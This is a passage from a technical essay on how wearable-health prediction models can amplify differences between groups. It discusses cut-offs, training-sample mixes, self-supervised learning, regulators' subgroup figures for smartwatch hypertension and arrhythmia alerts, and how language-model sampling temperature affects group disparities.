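The gap shrinks in both rows. In the first, it disappears because the model is equally accurate for both groups on active days and on inactive days. In the second, most of it remains because the model misses two-thirds of group B's active days. A smaller gap on the parity test set therefore shows that the mix of outcomes mattered, but readers need the exact ratios to judge how much unequal error rates contributed.

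### The missing measurements

Four measurements would separate most of the remaining explanations.

- The average score in each group, before the cut-off. If average scores match base rates but selection rates don't, the cut-off widened the gap. If the average scores already differ by more than the base rates do, the widening happened earlier. For hypertension, a clearly lower average score would point towards correlated conditions, while nearly equal averages would point towards the cut-off.

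- False negative and false positive rates in each group, for both the shared and the personalised models. These would show whether personalisation made fewer mistakes about users with diabetes or simply stopped predicting active days. They would also explain what remained of the gap on the parity test set.

- How well the same 48 hourly counts identify each group. Researchers could train a second model to recognise diabetes, hypertension or sex from those counts, then compare its AUROC with that of the activity model. If the counts revealed diabetes much better than the next day's activity, a shortcut would become more plausible. Hypertension needs a further check for age and other conditions, because recognising a group does little to reduce training error when its base rate is the same as everyone else's.

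- Results from repeated training runs. Subramonian and colleagues define the ADD using gaps averaged over different samples of training data, so a single shared model and a single pair of separate models give only a rough estimate. Repeating the training with new random settings would measure one source of variation, and resampling whole users would measure another.

Researchers could now make all four measurements with the data Schuetz and colleagues released. The release includes self-reported medical conditions, code, and a fixed test set of 3,569 people, 731 of them recorded as women. The team already calculates its intervals by resampling participants 1,000 times, but it reports subgroup results only by sex and age, not by health condition.

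The new data have limits that would affect such a study. Half of the participants contributed less than about a week of recordings, and the forecasting results include only 827 people from the test set, 569 of them men. A few people have more than ten years of data, so they could dominate the DIR if every day counted equally. Apple's health software doesn't record whether someone was inactive or had left the device at home. Schuetz and colleagues use rules of thumb to identify periods when nobody was wearing or carrying it, and a new analysis would need to check that those rules work equally well for women and for people whose illness keeps them still.

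## What happens when the data or the training is changed

One way to test an explanation for a gap between groups is to change the supposed cause and see whether the gap shrinks. Recruiting different people tests whether sampling caused the gap, and changing the training method while keeping the same data tests whether training did. A smaller gap doesn't by itself confirm the explanation, because a change can remove a gap without affecting its cause. For instance, a developer can always equalise two groups' selection rates by giving them different cut-offs, even if the gap came from a faulty sensor.

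### Recruiting at random and supplying the devices

MyHeart Counts collected data from people who had an iPhone and chose to install the app. *American Life in Realtime* (2023) describes a US study designed to reach a wider group. The study recruits by probability sampling, drawing people at random so that each has a known chance of selection, and it supplies the devices, so participants don't need to own one.

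Chaturvedi and colleagues reported a test of this design in *PNAS Nexus* in October 2025. They trained a model to detect COVID-19 on data from 1,038 participants, and its AUROC was 0.84 both on its own sample and outside it. A second model, trained on device owners in the much larger All of Us research programme, had an AUROC of 0.93 on its own sample but only 0.68 outside it. Its performance fell most among older women and non-white participants.

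The second model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Since guessing would score 0.5, the model lost 58% of its advantage over guessing (from 0.43 to 0.18). A shortage of participants doesn't obviously explain the drop, since 1,038 people were enough for the model that held up.

An AUROC can't show whether either model widened a difference in infection rates, but a weaker signal can lead to amplification once a developer adds a cut-off. If the inputs follow bell curves, the drop in AUROC corresponds to a fall in signal strength D from about 2.1 to 0.7. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 36%, that would lower the DIR of separate classifiers from about 0.68 to less than 0.4. A model could therefore amplify very little among device owners but a lot among everyone else.

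The two studies differed in how they recruited people and whether they supplied the device, so the result can't show which difference mattered. They may also have differed in their labels. If All of Us identified infections from medical records and the other study used surveys, the All of Us model would have been trained mostly on people ill enough to see a doctor. Severe cases are probably easier to detect, which would raise that model's AUROC on its own sample and lower it among people with mild infections.

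Researchers could use All of Us data to separate the effects of device ownership from those of recruitment because, according to *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset*, it covers 32,035 people who shared data from their own Fitbit and 22,474 who received one free. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* reports that the recipients included smaller proportions of women and White people than the owners did, and a larger proportion of people with incomes below $35,000. The recipients also walked less, so they would have a lower base rate of high-activity days under a fixed threshold.

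A useful experiment would train one model on owners and another on the same number of recipients, then test both on new people from each group. The data from both groups should cover the same months, because the recipients enrolled between February 2021 and September 2023 and some owners' records may go back further. This would not be a randomised trial, since the two groups differ in income and much else, but it would keep the programme and device brand the same.

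### Which days to keep

Researchers also change the data when they decide which days to analyse. A common rule discards any day with less than ten hours of wear. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* warns that this rule removes more data from some populations than others. Suppose a majority group contributes 1,000 days, 90% of which meet the rule, and a minority group contributes 200 days, 60% of which meet it. The rule would leave 900 days and 120 days, and the minority's share of the data would fall from 17% to 12%.

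The alternative is to keep every day and include the hours of wear as an input, so that the model can adjust for days with less wear. This loses no data, but the simplest version assumes that steps increase linearly with hours of wear. Also, if people with a chronic condition wear their watches for fewer hours, a predictive model could use wear time as a proxy for the condition and lower their scores.

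### Changing the ratio of men to women

In *Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation*, Rahman, Lim and Chung (2025) tested the effect of sampling more directly by training the same models on data from different mixes of men and women. Twelve men and ten women each wore 12 motion sensors while carrying a box along a 24-metre corridor, in one hand or both. The box weighed 4.5, 13.6 or 22.7 kg, and the models estimated its weight from the way the person moved.

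In this task, unlike with step counts, the researchers knew every weight exactly, and each person was supposed to carry each weight equally often. The true average was therefore 13.6 kg for both sexes, but the models tended to estimate lower weights for boxes carried by women than for those carried by men. Unequal base rates and faulty labels can't explain that gap. For a model that predicts a number, this is equivalent to amplifying a difference that doesn't exist in the labels.

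The team used five male-to-female ratios and tested each model on people who were not in its training data. The table shows which sex had the significantly larger error. "Neither" means the difference was not significant, though with only 22 people there could still be one.

| Men to women in training | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Random forest | Ordinary autoencoder | Autoencoder that separates sex |
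|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9:0.1 | Women | Neither | Women | Neither | Women |
| 0.7:0.3 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Men | Neither |
| 0.5:0.5 | Neither | Men | Neither | Men | Neither |
| 0.3:0.7 | Men | Men | Men | Men | Men |
| 0.1:0.9 | Men | Men | Men | Men | Neither |

For the first three models, each sex's error fell as its share of the training data rose. Since the researchers controlled that share, this is good evidence that the make-up of the sample can cause unequal error.

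Balancing the sample did not always close the gap between men and women. With equal numbers of each, the support vector machine's average error was still 0.50 kg larger for men, and the ordinary autoencoder also did significantly worse for them. The random forest showed no significant gap on the same data, so the learning method seems to matter as well as the sample. Men's loads may also be harder to estimate from movement, perhaps because a heavy box changes a stronger person's walk less. Training separate models for each sex would help settle this.

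The nearest-neighbour results deserve little weight because the model was no more accurate than guessing the same value every time. Its average error over the whole study was 6.13 kg, while always guessing 13.6 kg would give an error of about 6.07 kg. The model, which predicts from the most similar recordings in the training data, had the largest gap at 0.9:0.1, where its error was 1.49 kg greater for women.

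It is also hard to tell whether women needed more examples from women or fewer from men, because changing the ratio can change both. And if the researchers set the ratios by counting people, a 90% male training set could have included only one woman, because there were only 12 men. The result would then depend a good deal on how she walked.

### A model that sets sex aside

The last column of the table shows a model that Rahman and colleagues designed to ignore sex-related differences in movement. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a recording into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the recording from them. This one produces two lists, and learns to predict the person's sex from the first and the weight of the box from the second. Training penalises it if either list can also be used for the other prediction. In use, the model estimates the weight from the second list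 alone, so it doesn't need the wearer's sex as an input.

This model was the most accurate of the five, and its errors were the most even. Its average error was 3.42 kg, compared with 4.17 kg for the ordinary autoencoder. When a repair raises accuracy, Leino and colleagues' work suggests that the original model was giving some inputs too much weight.

The result may not carry over to activity goals. Everyone carried the same weights, so sex gave no information about the weight of the box, and discarding it would not in itself make a model less accurate. But women and men in MyHeart Counts had somewhat different base rates, so removing everything related to sex from their step histories could make predictions less accurate.

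The new model still had a significant gap at two of the five ratios, including 0.9:0.1, where it did worse for women. MyHeart Counts has about five men for every woman, which puts it between that ratio and 0.7:0.3.

When there is little data from one group, developers can also train a model on data from elsewhere first. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Odonga and colleagues on freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step that affects some people with Parkinson's disease. In that work, models first trained on data from other sites and on general activity recordings detected freezing more accurately and more fairly.

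### Learning from signals before seeing labels

Self-supervised training goes further by using recordings without labels. Yfantidou and colleagues expected it to reduce bias because labels would have less influence on what the network learned. They make two altered copies of each recording by rescaling it or turning it upside down. They then train the network to produce similar representations for copies of the same recording and different representations for copies of different recordings. Finally, they add a small classifier and train it with labels, either freezing the network's earlier layers or training them too.

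The best version froze the middle of three layers. The table compares this version with ordinary supervised training. Deviation from parity is the study's averaged fairness measure, described earlier.

| Dataset and task | AUROC, supervised | AUROC, self-supervised | Deviation, supervised | Deviation, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, deaths in hospital | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
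| MESA, sleep or wakefulness | 0.830 | 0.811 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| GLOBEM, depression | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The headline result, up to 30% more fairness for about 2% less performance, comes from GLOBEM, the dataset in which the models could hardly predict depression at all. The AUROC fell by 2%, but the supervised model's advantage over guessing fell by 29%, from 0.034 to 0.024. A model that guesses at random treats all groups alike on average, so getting closer to guessing could itself look like an improvement in fairness.

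For users with disabilities, the measure improved but the model became less useful. Their selection rate rose from 0.77 to 0.94 times that of other users. However, the ratio of their false negative rate to that of other users went from 0.96 to 1.48, so the model became much more likely to miss depression in these users than in others. Their AUROC also fell by about half. The estimates for this small group are very uncertain, but they don't suggest that the change helped people with chronic conditions.

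The MIMIC-III gain is more credible, although it depends on the averaging method. The paper's appendix lists 25 ratios for that dataset, five for each of five characteristics. Their unweighted average distance from 1 is 0.256 for the supervised model and 0.251 for the self-supervised one, a fall of 2% instead of the reported 13%. The published averages must be based on a different selection or weighting of the ratios.

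All of the improvement in the plain average came from the comparison between women and men, where the deviation fell from 0.166 to 0.105. Across the other four characteristics, it rose slightly, from 0.279 to 0.288. The figures for sex are also the most relevant to amplification. Women in the test data died about 1.10 times as often as men, and self-supervised training cut the predicted ratio from 1.26 to 1.16. This removed more than half of the excess over the actual ratio, using the same patients and labels. It is some of the best evidence from health data that training can affect amplification, but it comes from one comparison, and the paper gives no intervals for the ratios.

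For age, the same measure improved even though the predictions moved further from the actual difference in death rates. The supervised model had already understated older patients' higher death rate, with a ratio of 1.35 instead of 1.63, and the self-supervised model lowered the ratio to 1.19, which is within the range the study treats as fair. The ratio of false negative rates rose from 1.09 to 1.19, so missed deaths became relatively more common among older patients.

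*Evaluating Fairness in Self-supervised and Supervised Models for Sequential Data* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper that uses only MIMIC-III, compared groups by their total error rates. The average deviation from equality fell from 0.125 to 0.095, and AUROC was 1% lower. Contrary to what Yfantidou and colleagues argue, groups with equal total error rates can have different false positive and false negative rates, as they did under model X in the first example.

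In the longer paper, which covers all three datasets, the researchers also measured the distance between the networks' internal descriptions of typical MIMIC-III patients from different groups. This distance was 70% larger in the self-supervised network. That is some evidence against the idea that models amplify differences because they can recognise groups, since the self-supervised network apparently separated the groups more clearly yet widened the gap between women and men less. But the comparison may be misleading if the self-supervised network's internal numbers were larger overall.

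In the other test, the researchers gave each ethnic group the same number of labelled examples, from 10 to 150. Up to about 20 examples per group, the two methods were about equally far from parity. From 40 onwards, the self-supervised model improved faster. This fits the view that small samples cause some of the unfairness, since a network that has already learned the patterns in ordinary signals needs fewer labelled examples.

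Much larger models are now pretrained on wearable data and then adapted to particular tasks. Erturk's *Beyond Sensor Data* describes one trained on more than 2.5 billion hours of recordings from 162,000 people and tested on 57 health tasks. Developers often keep such a model fixed and train only a small final part for each task. In MIMIC-III, this approach produced the worst result for women, a selection ratio of 1.92. A model trained on so much data could behave very differently from a three-layer network, but the MIMIC-III result is a good reason to compare base rates and selection rates by group for each task.

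Simpler changes to training include penalising large weights and stopping early, but theoretical and experimental results conflict on how these affect error gaps.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. Suppose again that 50% of group A's days and 36% of group B's are high-activity days, that the signal strength is 1, and that the scores are calibrated in both groups. Group A keeps a cut-off of 0.5, which selects 50% of its days. Its false negative and false positive rates are both 31%. The table shows four choices for group B.

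| Aim | Cut-off for group B | DIR | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 0.50 | 0.52 | 53% | 14% | 72% |
| Match the base rate | 0.42 | 0.72 | 40% | 23% | 71% |
| Equal error rates | 0.36 | 0.89 | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| Equal selection rates | 0.33 | 1.00 | 26% | 36% | 67% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.42 removes all the amplification and reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss is small because a day with a score between 0.42 and 0.50 is almost as likely to be a yes as a no, so changing the answer from no to yes adds few errors overall. In the earlier example with only two scores in each group, removing the amplification the same way reduced accuracy by about six points, because none of group B's remaining days scored close to the cut-off. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many cases score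 close to the cut-off.

Going further has greater drawbacks. Predictions of a high-activity day in group B are right 65% of the time in the first row and 53% of the time in the last. That drop might be acceptable for a step goal, but if the prediction led to a medical test, the extra false alarms would all fall on group B.

Separate cut-offs also require the app to know each user's group. Users with diabetes would have to disclose it, and two users with the same score of 0.45 could get different goals because one had disclosed diabetes. A cut-off for everyone with diabetes might still serve women with diabetes badly, and a separate cut-off for those women would be based on data from very few people. No cut-off can help much if the scores hardly rank people at all, as in the depression study by Adler and colleagues.

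In *Toward Mitigating Sex Bias in Pilot Trainees' Stress and Fatigue Modeling*, Pfeifer, Vhaduri and colleagues (2024) applied this method to survey answers from college students, using Fairlearn's tool for choosing cut-offs. The model used answers about stress, sleep and fatigue, along with age and sex, to predict whether a student was training to be a pilot, and did not predict stress, despite the paper's title.

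Before the adjustment, the model classed 36% of women and 74% of men as trainee pilots. Afterwards, the figures were 46% and 44%. Pfeifer and colleagues describe this as an 88% improvement in the average difference between the sexes. However, among the 48 students left after data cleaning, 9 of the 23 women (39%) and 19 of the 25 men (76%) were trainee pilots. The original model had roughly reproduced the difference in its labels, so the adjustment removed a true difference rather than one the model had amplified.

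The paper does not report how the adjustment affected accuracy, but a group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. That difference is about 32 percentage points for men and about 7 for women. If the test samples resembled the 48 students, at least a fifth of the predictions must have been wrong after the adjustment.

A second adjustment, aimed at equal error rates, looks more useful. The false negative rate for women fell from 20% to about 3%, while the rate for men rose only from 3.8% to 4.3%. Readers can't tell whether false positives increased here either, because the paper doesn't give the false positive rates for each sex. The very small p-values come from repeating the analysis 30 times on the same 48 students, which shows that the method gives similar results each time but not that it would work on other students.

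### An experiment that would separate the causes

Some of these changes are better tests of cause than others. The load experiment shows that the mix of people in the training data can create unequal error even when the labels are exact and the base rates are equal. The MIMIC-III results suggest that the training method can alter amplification even when the data stay the same. Separate cut-offs would have closed the gap in selection rates in either case, so their success doesn't show what caused a gap.

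None of these studies varied both the sample and the training method on wearable data while recording base rates, average scores and selection rates for each group. The MyHeart Counts data would suit such a study. Researchers could train a model on about 820 women, add 820 men, and then add the remaining 3,280 men, testing on the same unseen women each time. If the model made more errors about women as men were added, the cause would be training one model on both sexes. If adding men made no difference but recruiting more women reduced those errors, the cause would be too few examples of women. If neither change made much difference, step counts would probably be a poor guide to women's activity.

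Repeating each step with ordinary and self-supervised training would show whether the training method affects the result. The same design would work for diabetes or hypertension, with users who don't have the condition in place of the men. However, there may be too few people with each condition for a precise result.

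## Whether the explanation carries over to safety-relevant health AI

Models similar to those that set step goals now warn people about high blood pressure, irregular heart rhythms and falls. The cut-off mechanism should amplify differences in prediction rates between groups in these systems when the groups have different base rates, the inputs are only weakly informative about the outcome, the system turns each score into a yes or a no, and a person's group is easy to recognise.

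The fourth condition can reverse the effect. In the earlier table with base rates of 50% and 36% and a signal strength of 1, separate models for each group lowered the DIR from 0.72 to 0.52, but a shared model that couldn't tell the groups apart raised it to 0.89. The conditions concern only prediction rates, so a system can meet none of them and still make far more errors for one group, for example because nobody in that group took part in its development.

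### Alerts for high blood pressure

Apple's blood-pressure alert is a useful test case because two regulators have published its results by group. The trial's targets were to detect 30% of people with hypertension and send no alert to 90% of people without it, according to the *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical devices agency. The feature met both targets but missed 59% of people with hypertension.

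The US FDA (2025) published the ratios below. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the alert catches (1 minus the false negative rate), and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. Each ratio is the first group's figure divided by the second's, with its 95% interval in brackets.

| Comparison | Ratio of sensitivities | Ratio of specificities |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 to 60 and over | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
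| Body mass index up to 30 to over 30 | 0.67 (0.55–0.81) | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) |
| Women to men | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) | 0.97 (0.93–1.03) |
| Hispanic to not Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07–1.88) | 1.02 (0.97–1.06) |
| Lighter to darker skin | 1.11 (0.84–1.47) | 0.98 (0.93–1.02) |

The result for women is fairly reassuring but imprecise. The alert's sensitivity for women could be 23% lower than for men or 12% higher. The filing also concludes that the alert works as well for Asian participants as for others, which is harder to accept because the adjusted ratio of non-Asian to Asian sensitivity is 1.42, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.35. Sensitivity might therefore be less than half as high for Asian users as for others. Neither regulator's document gives results for people with diabetes or other chronic conditions.

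The differences by age and body mass index are much clearer. The alert catches a smaller share of cases among people under 60, but it also gives them fewer false alarms. A weaker signal would normally increase both missed cases and false alarms. More likely, the model gives younger people lower scores than older people with the same blood pressure.

A rough calculation suggests that the model separates people with hypertension from those without it about equally well in both age groups. If two-thirds of the participants with hypertension and four-fifths of those without it were under 60, the alert caught about 36% of cases among younger people and 52% among older people. It also wrongly alerted about 6% of younger people without hypertension and 14% of older people without it. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the average scores of people with and without hypertension differ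 by about 1.2 standard deviations in the younger group and 1.1 in the older group.

Apple suggests that older and heavier users may have more advanced disease or higher-risk blood vessels. Severity does affect detection, since the alert caught 30% of stage 1 cases and 54% of the more serious stage 2 cases. But Apple adjusted the ratios for blood pressure, so milder hypertension among younger people should not explain most of the gap. The model may instead be using signs of age in the pulse signal as evidence of hypertension. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

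Such a difference in scores matters more when the cut-off is strict. Suppose the signal strength is 1.2 in both groups, but older people's scores are 0.45 standard deviations higher than those of younger people in the same health. The table shows the effect as a developer raises the shared cut-off to reduce false alarms.

| False positive rate, younger | Cases caught, younger | Cases caught, older | Ratio |
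|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 87% | 0.86 |
| 6% | 36% | 54% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 13% | 25% | 0.52 |

A small shift affects few cases when the cut-off is lenient, because most cases in both groups score well above it. When the cut-off is strict, only the highest scores pass, so the same shift removes a much larger fraction of the younger group's alerts.

### Does the blood-pressure alert amplify the age gap?

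The difference in prediction rates between groups depends on missed cases, false alarms and how common hypertension is in each group, so missing more cases in one group does not necessarily amplify that difference. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) describes an analysis of American adults who had not been diagnosed with hypertension. Among those under 30, 14% had hypertension, and an alert would raise that probability to 47%. Among those aged 60 and over, 45% had it, and an alert would raise the probability to 81%. Without an alert, the older group's probability would still be 34%, so the lack of an alert should not reassure them much.

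Those estimates assume that the alert is equally accurate at every age. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that an alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35 and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.64. Applying these multipliers to each age group's base rate gives almost exactly the published percentages, so the differences between age groups come from base rates alone.

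The next table adds rough accuracy figures by age, using the figures for everyone under 60 to represent people under 30. The last row is hypothetical and assumes a calibrated model with a signal strength of 1.2 that also receives each user's age group and sends an alert when the probability of hypertension exceeds 50%.

| | Under 30 | 60 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have undiagnosed hypertension | 14% | 45% | 0.31 |
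| Get an alert, if accuracy is equal | 12% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Get an alert, with accuracy varying by age | 10% | 31% | 0.33 |
| Get an alert, if age is an input | 4% | 42% | 0.10 |

On these figures, the current alert does not amplify the age difference. False alarms add alerts in the younger group, which partly offsets the cases missed there. The hypothetical version would greatly amplify the difference, catching 18% of cases among people under 30 and 67% among people aged 60 and over.

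This is a practical concern because the FDA has already approved a plan under which Apple may add demographic inputs without a new application. Apple would have to show that the updated feature performs no worse than the original. If the two age groups in the table were the same size, the hypothetical model would catch about 55% of all cases, compared with about 48% for the current alert, and the false positive rate would rise only from about 9% to 10%. The updated feature could therefore look better overall while being much worse for younger users. The plan includes demographic requirements for testing, but the public summary doesn't specify whether each group must meet the standard separately.

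### Irregular rhythms and falls

There is less evidence by group on alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In the trial behind the FDA (2023) clearance of Samsung's alert, the watch detected the condition in 68% of people who had it, but the public summary gives no figures by sex or age. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA summaries, Apple's alert detected 124 of 140 cases. If half of those 140 people were women, the difference in detection rate between the sexes would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

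Much larger studies can't fill this gap. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews three studies with more than a million participants in total. None measured sensitivity across all participants. People aged 65 and over made up only 1.8% to 12.1% of participants, according to *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*. In the Apple study, 3.1% of this age group received an alert, compared with 0.5% of all participants. To find out whether the alerts exaggerated the true difference, researchers would also need to know how many people without an alert had atrial fibrillation.

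The alert's rule could widen a detection gap caused by differences in signal quality. In the version that Johnson and colleagues describe, the Apple Watch normally checks the pulse every two hours, or every 15 minutes after an irregular reading, and sends an alert when five out of six checks are irregular. Suppose two people have continuous atrial fibrillation, but each check detects it 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least five irregular readings is 97% for the first person and 66% for the second. Requiring only three irregular readings would raise the probability of an alert to at least 98% for both, but it would also cause more false alarms.

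The real gap would probably be smaller, because the watch skips many poor readings and tries again on later days. The same rule favours people with long episodes, since six checks at 15-minute intervals take an hour and a quarter. Either effect could occur even if the base rates were equal.

Fall detection fits the base-rate explanation worst. Falls affect about 60% of older wheelchair and scooter users, yet *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that current detectors do not accurately recognise falls from wheelchairs and scooters. If training had simply magnified base rates, a group with frequent falls would tend to get too many alerts.

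The problem more likely lies in the signal and in who took part in testing. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* explains that wearable detectors look for a rapid change in orientation followed by a hard impact. Developers mostly tested them on healthy volunteers who fell on purpose, and two of the systems reached 100% accuracy in these tests. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* that watches and phones still have trouble detecting soft falls in real use. For example, someone who slides out of a wheelchair may never produce the impact that detectors look for.

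Rice and colleagues built a fall-detection algorithm specifically for wheelchair and scooter users and report accuracy above 99%. If it is that accurate in daily life, the sensors were adequate and earlier developers had designed their algorithms for other kinds of falls.

### Foundation models for wearable data

A wearable foundation model learns general patterns from unlabelled recordings, and developers then adapt it to particular health tasks. In *HiMAE*, Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025) used about 80,000 hours of pulse recordings from 47,644 people in seven Samsung studies. They describe the participants as demographically broad, but they evaluate classification tasks mainly by overall AUROC, which can't reveal bias amplification.

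Measuring amplification requires knowing which group each person belongs to. If 40% of people in a test set have hypertension and a model flags 40% as having it, the model might have flagged the right share of women and men, or far too many of one and too few of the other.

However, group labels serve different purposes in pretraining and testing. Pretraining uses no health outcomes and produces no yes-or-no predictions, so amplification in the sense of the DIR can't occur at that stage. Researchers could measure amplification in the finished system if they knew the groups in the test set, even if the pretraining data had no demographic information. But without demographic information in the pretraining data, they couldn't tell whether a group fared badly because it was scarce there.

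Inferring the missing labels from the signals could work for sex but not for most chronic conditions, judging by the results in *WavesFM* (2026), which presents a model of raw sensor waveforms.

| What the model identifies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Male sex | 0.992 |
| Age 50 or over | 0.951 |
| Obesity | 0.913 |
| Diabetes | 0.791 |
| Hypertension | 0.719 |

If the scores follow bell curves, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.992 can identify about 95% of women and men correctly. A diabetes classifier with equal error rates for people with and without the condition would be right about 72% of the time. If one person in ten had diabetes, nearly four-fifths of the people it labelled diabetic would not have the condition, so any comparison between the inferred groups would mean very little.

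The same figures suggest that these models meet two of the conditions for amplification. They recognise sex and age much more easily than hypertension. An AUROC of 0.719 corresponds to a signal strength of about 0.8. With base rates of 50% and 36%, separate classifiers with that signal would have a DIR of about 0.45, compared with 0.72 for the base rates themselves. The signal within each group may be even weaker, because some of the overall AUROC probably comes from recognising age. The theory predicts this amplification, but the AUROCs alone can't confirm it.

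Withholding demographic details may do little to stop a large model from using them. Narayanswamy and colleagues found that on 33 of 35 tasks, adding demographic inputs helped the largest version of SensorFM less than it helped smaller versions and ordinary supervised models. They suggest that the model may learn those traits from the sensor data. On 6 of the 30 tasks where they compared the two, SensorFM did no better than a simple model that used only demographic details. A demographics-only model gives the same score to everyone with the same details, so any cut-off classifies them all the same way, whatever their health.

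Newer studies report results by group, but they rarely use measures that would detect amplification. Schuetz and colleagues report each model's lowest score among women, men, younger people and older people. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, improved on a simple linear model's health predictions by 12.3% overall but by only 9.6% in the worst group. Like the forecasting scores, though, these figures are relative to a baseline within each group, so they can't show amplification.

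*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) presents a model that generates a user's possible future wearable data. Its evaluation compares predictions made from real data with those made from generated data by age, body mass index and sex, using the AUROC in each group. This is a good check that the generated data keep useful information, but an AUROC within a group could miss an error that affects everyone in the group equally, such as generating 10% too few steps for every woman.

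Another approach is to build a model for one group. *FemWear* (2026) adapts an open, general wearable model to women's health by training 239,236 additional parameters. This improved predictions for selected menstrual, symptom, mood and sleep outcomes, but in a stricter test that separated participants, only the trends for menstruation onset and cramps remained positive. Some of these outcomes have no male comparison, so the DIR does not apply to them. For outcomes that women and men share, such as sleep, the personalisation results in MyHeart Counts are a reason to check selection rates as well as accuracy.

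### Language models that give health advice

Some of these systems now include language models. *Large Language Models for Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Ferrara, 2024) describes PhysioLLM, which combines wearable data with information about a user's circumstances to offer personal health insights. Narayanswamy and colleagues gave SensorFM's predictions to a language-model health agent. Four clinicians rated the agent's summaries for 31 real people as safer and more personal than those it wrote from the wearable data alone. However, the sample was too small to show much about differences between groups.

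A language model's word choice involves something like a cut-off. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one. Suppose a model has to recommend a high or a low step goal. From the information it has about the users, it assigns the high goal a probability of 0.64 in group A and 0.36 in group B, which match the true proportions.

If the software samples from the probabilities, 64% of group A and 36% of group B get the high goal. If it always takes the more likely answer, the figures become 100% and 0%. Adjusting a setting called temperature gives percentages between these. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

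| How the software chooses | High goal, group A | High goal, group B | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 1 | 64% | 36% | 0.56 |
| Samples at temperature 0.5 | 76% | 24% | 0.32 |
| Samples at temperature 0.2 | 95% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Always takes the likelier answer | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Sampling has the same drawback as picking active days at random. It would give only 54% of people the right goal, compared with 64% for always choosing the more likely goal, and a user who asked twice might get two different goals. A better solution is to use more information about each person, so that the model's probabilities depend less on the group.

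The conditions for amplification could easily occur in a conversation. Users often state their sex or illness, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The signal in the wearable data may also be weak. When Schuetz and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models to predict health outcomes from such data, the models generally did worse than the baseline methods. A language model that learns little from step counts might rely more on a user's mention of diabetes, though those results don't show that it does.

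The parallel with the cut-off leaves out a good deal. A language model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, and even if they matched its training text perfectly, they might not match how active people are. Health advice is also much longer than one word, so a model can explain its uncertainty or ask whether walking hurts, and it may never have to choose between two goals.

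Preference training makes the comparison even harder. After a model has learned from text, developers commonly train it further to produce answers that people rate highly, which changes the probabilities themselves. In the example, suppose raters like cautious advice and training triples the odds of the low goal for everyone. The high goal would then go to 37% of group A and 16% of group B. The gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to 21, but the DIR would fall from 0.56 to 0.42. If raters instead disliked advice that varied by sex, training could reduce the difference on both measures.

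Researchers could test the parallel directly by giving a model the same step history many times, changing only the user's stated sex or condition, and comparing the goals it recommends. If about 40% of answers recommend the high goal, reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference would take roughly 1,500 answers for each version. Repeating the test at several sampling temperatures would show how much of any gap comes from how the model picks its words.

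A clear difference in such an experiment would show that the stated group affects the advice. To prove amplification, the researchers would also need to know how much real outcomes differ between people with the same step history. If women and men with the same history are equally active the next day, the data would give no reason to predict less activity for women. However, a person who takes insulin may need different advice from someone who has the same step count but does not take it.

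### When predictions become training data

The labels have been fixed in all the calculations so far, but a system that people use can change the data used to train its successor. Suppose a woman and a man both walk 9,500 steps a day, and an app wrongly gives her a goal of 6,000 and correctly gives him one of 10,000. Suppose also that each person's activity moves a fifth of the way towards the goal every month.

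| | Start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, goal of 6,000 | 9,500 | 8,800 | 8,240 | 7,792 |
| Man, goal of 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,600 | 9,680 | 9,744 |

If the app counts anyone above 8,000 steps as active, the woman is inactive by the third month, so the original mistake now looks like a correct prediction. A new model trained on the later data would learn a real difference between two people who began with the same activity. An audit of that model would find only propagation, because the gap widened before its training data existed.

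This loop is conjecture. It depends on people walking less when an app sets them a low goal, and many may ignore the goal or enjoy beating it. If goals can raise activity but not lower it, the woman would stay at 9,500 and the gap would grow much more slowly. A randomised trial could settle this by giving similar users different goals and tracking their steps for several months.

Health alerts could create a similar loop through diagnoses. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups have hypertension, and they learn about it only from a watch that catches 52% of cases in one group and 36% in the other. Medical records would then show hypertension in 15.6% and 10.8% of people, a DIR of 0.69, although the true ratio is 1. A model trained on those records would predict less hypertension in the second group.

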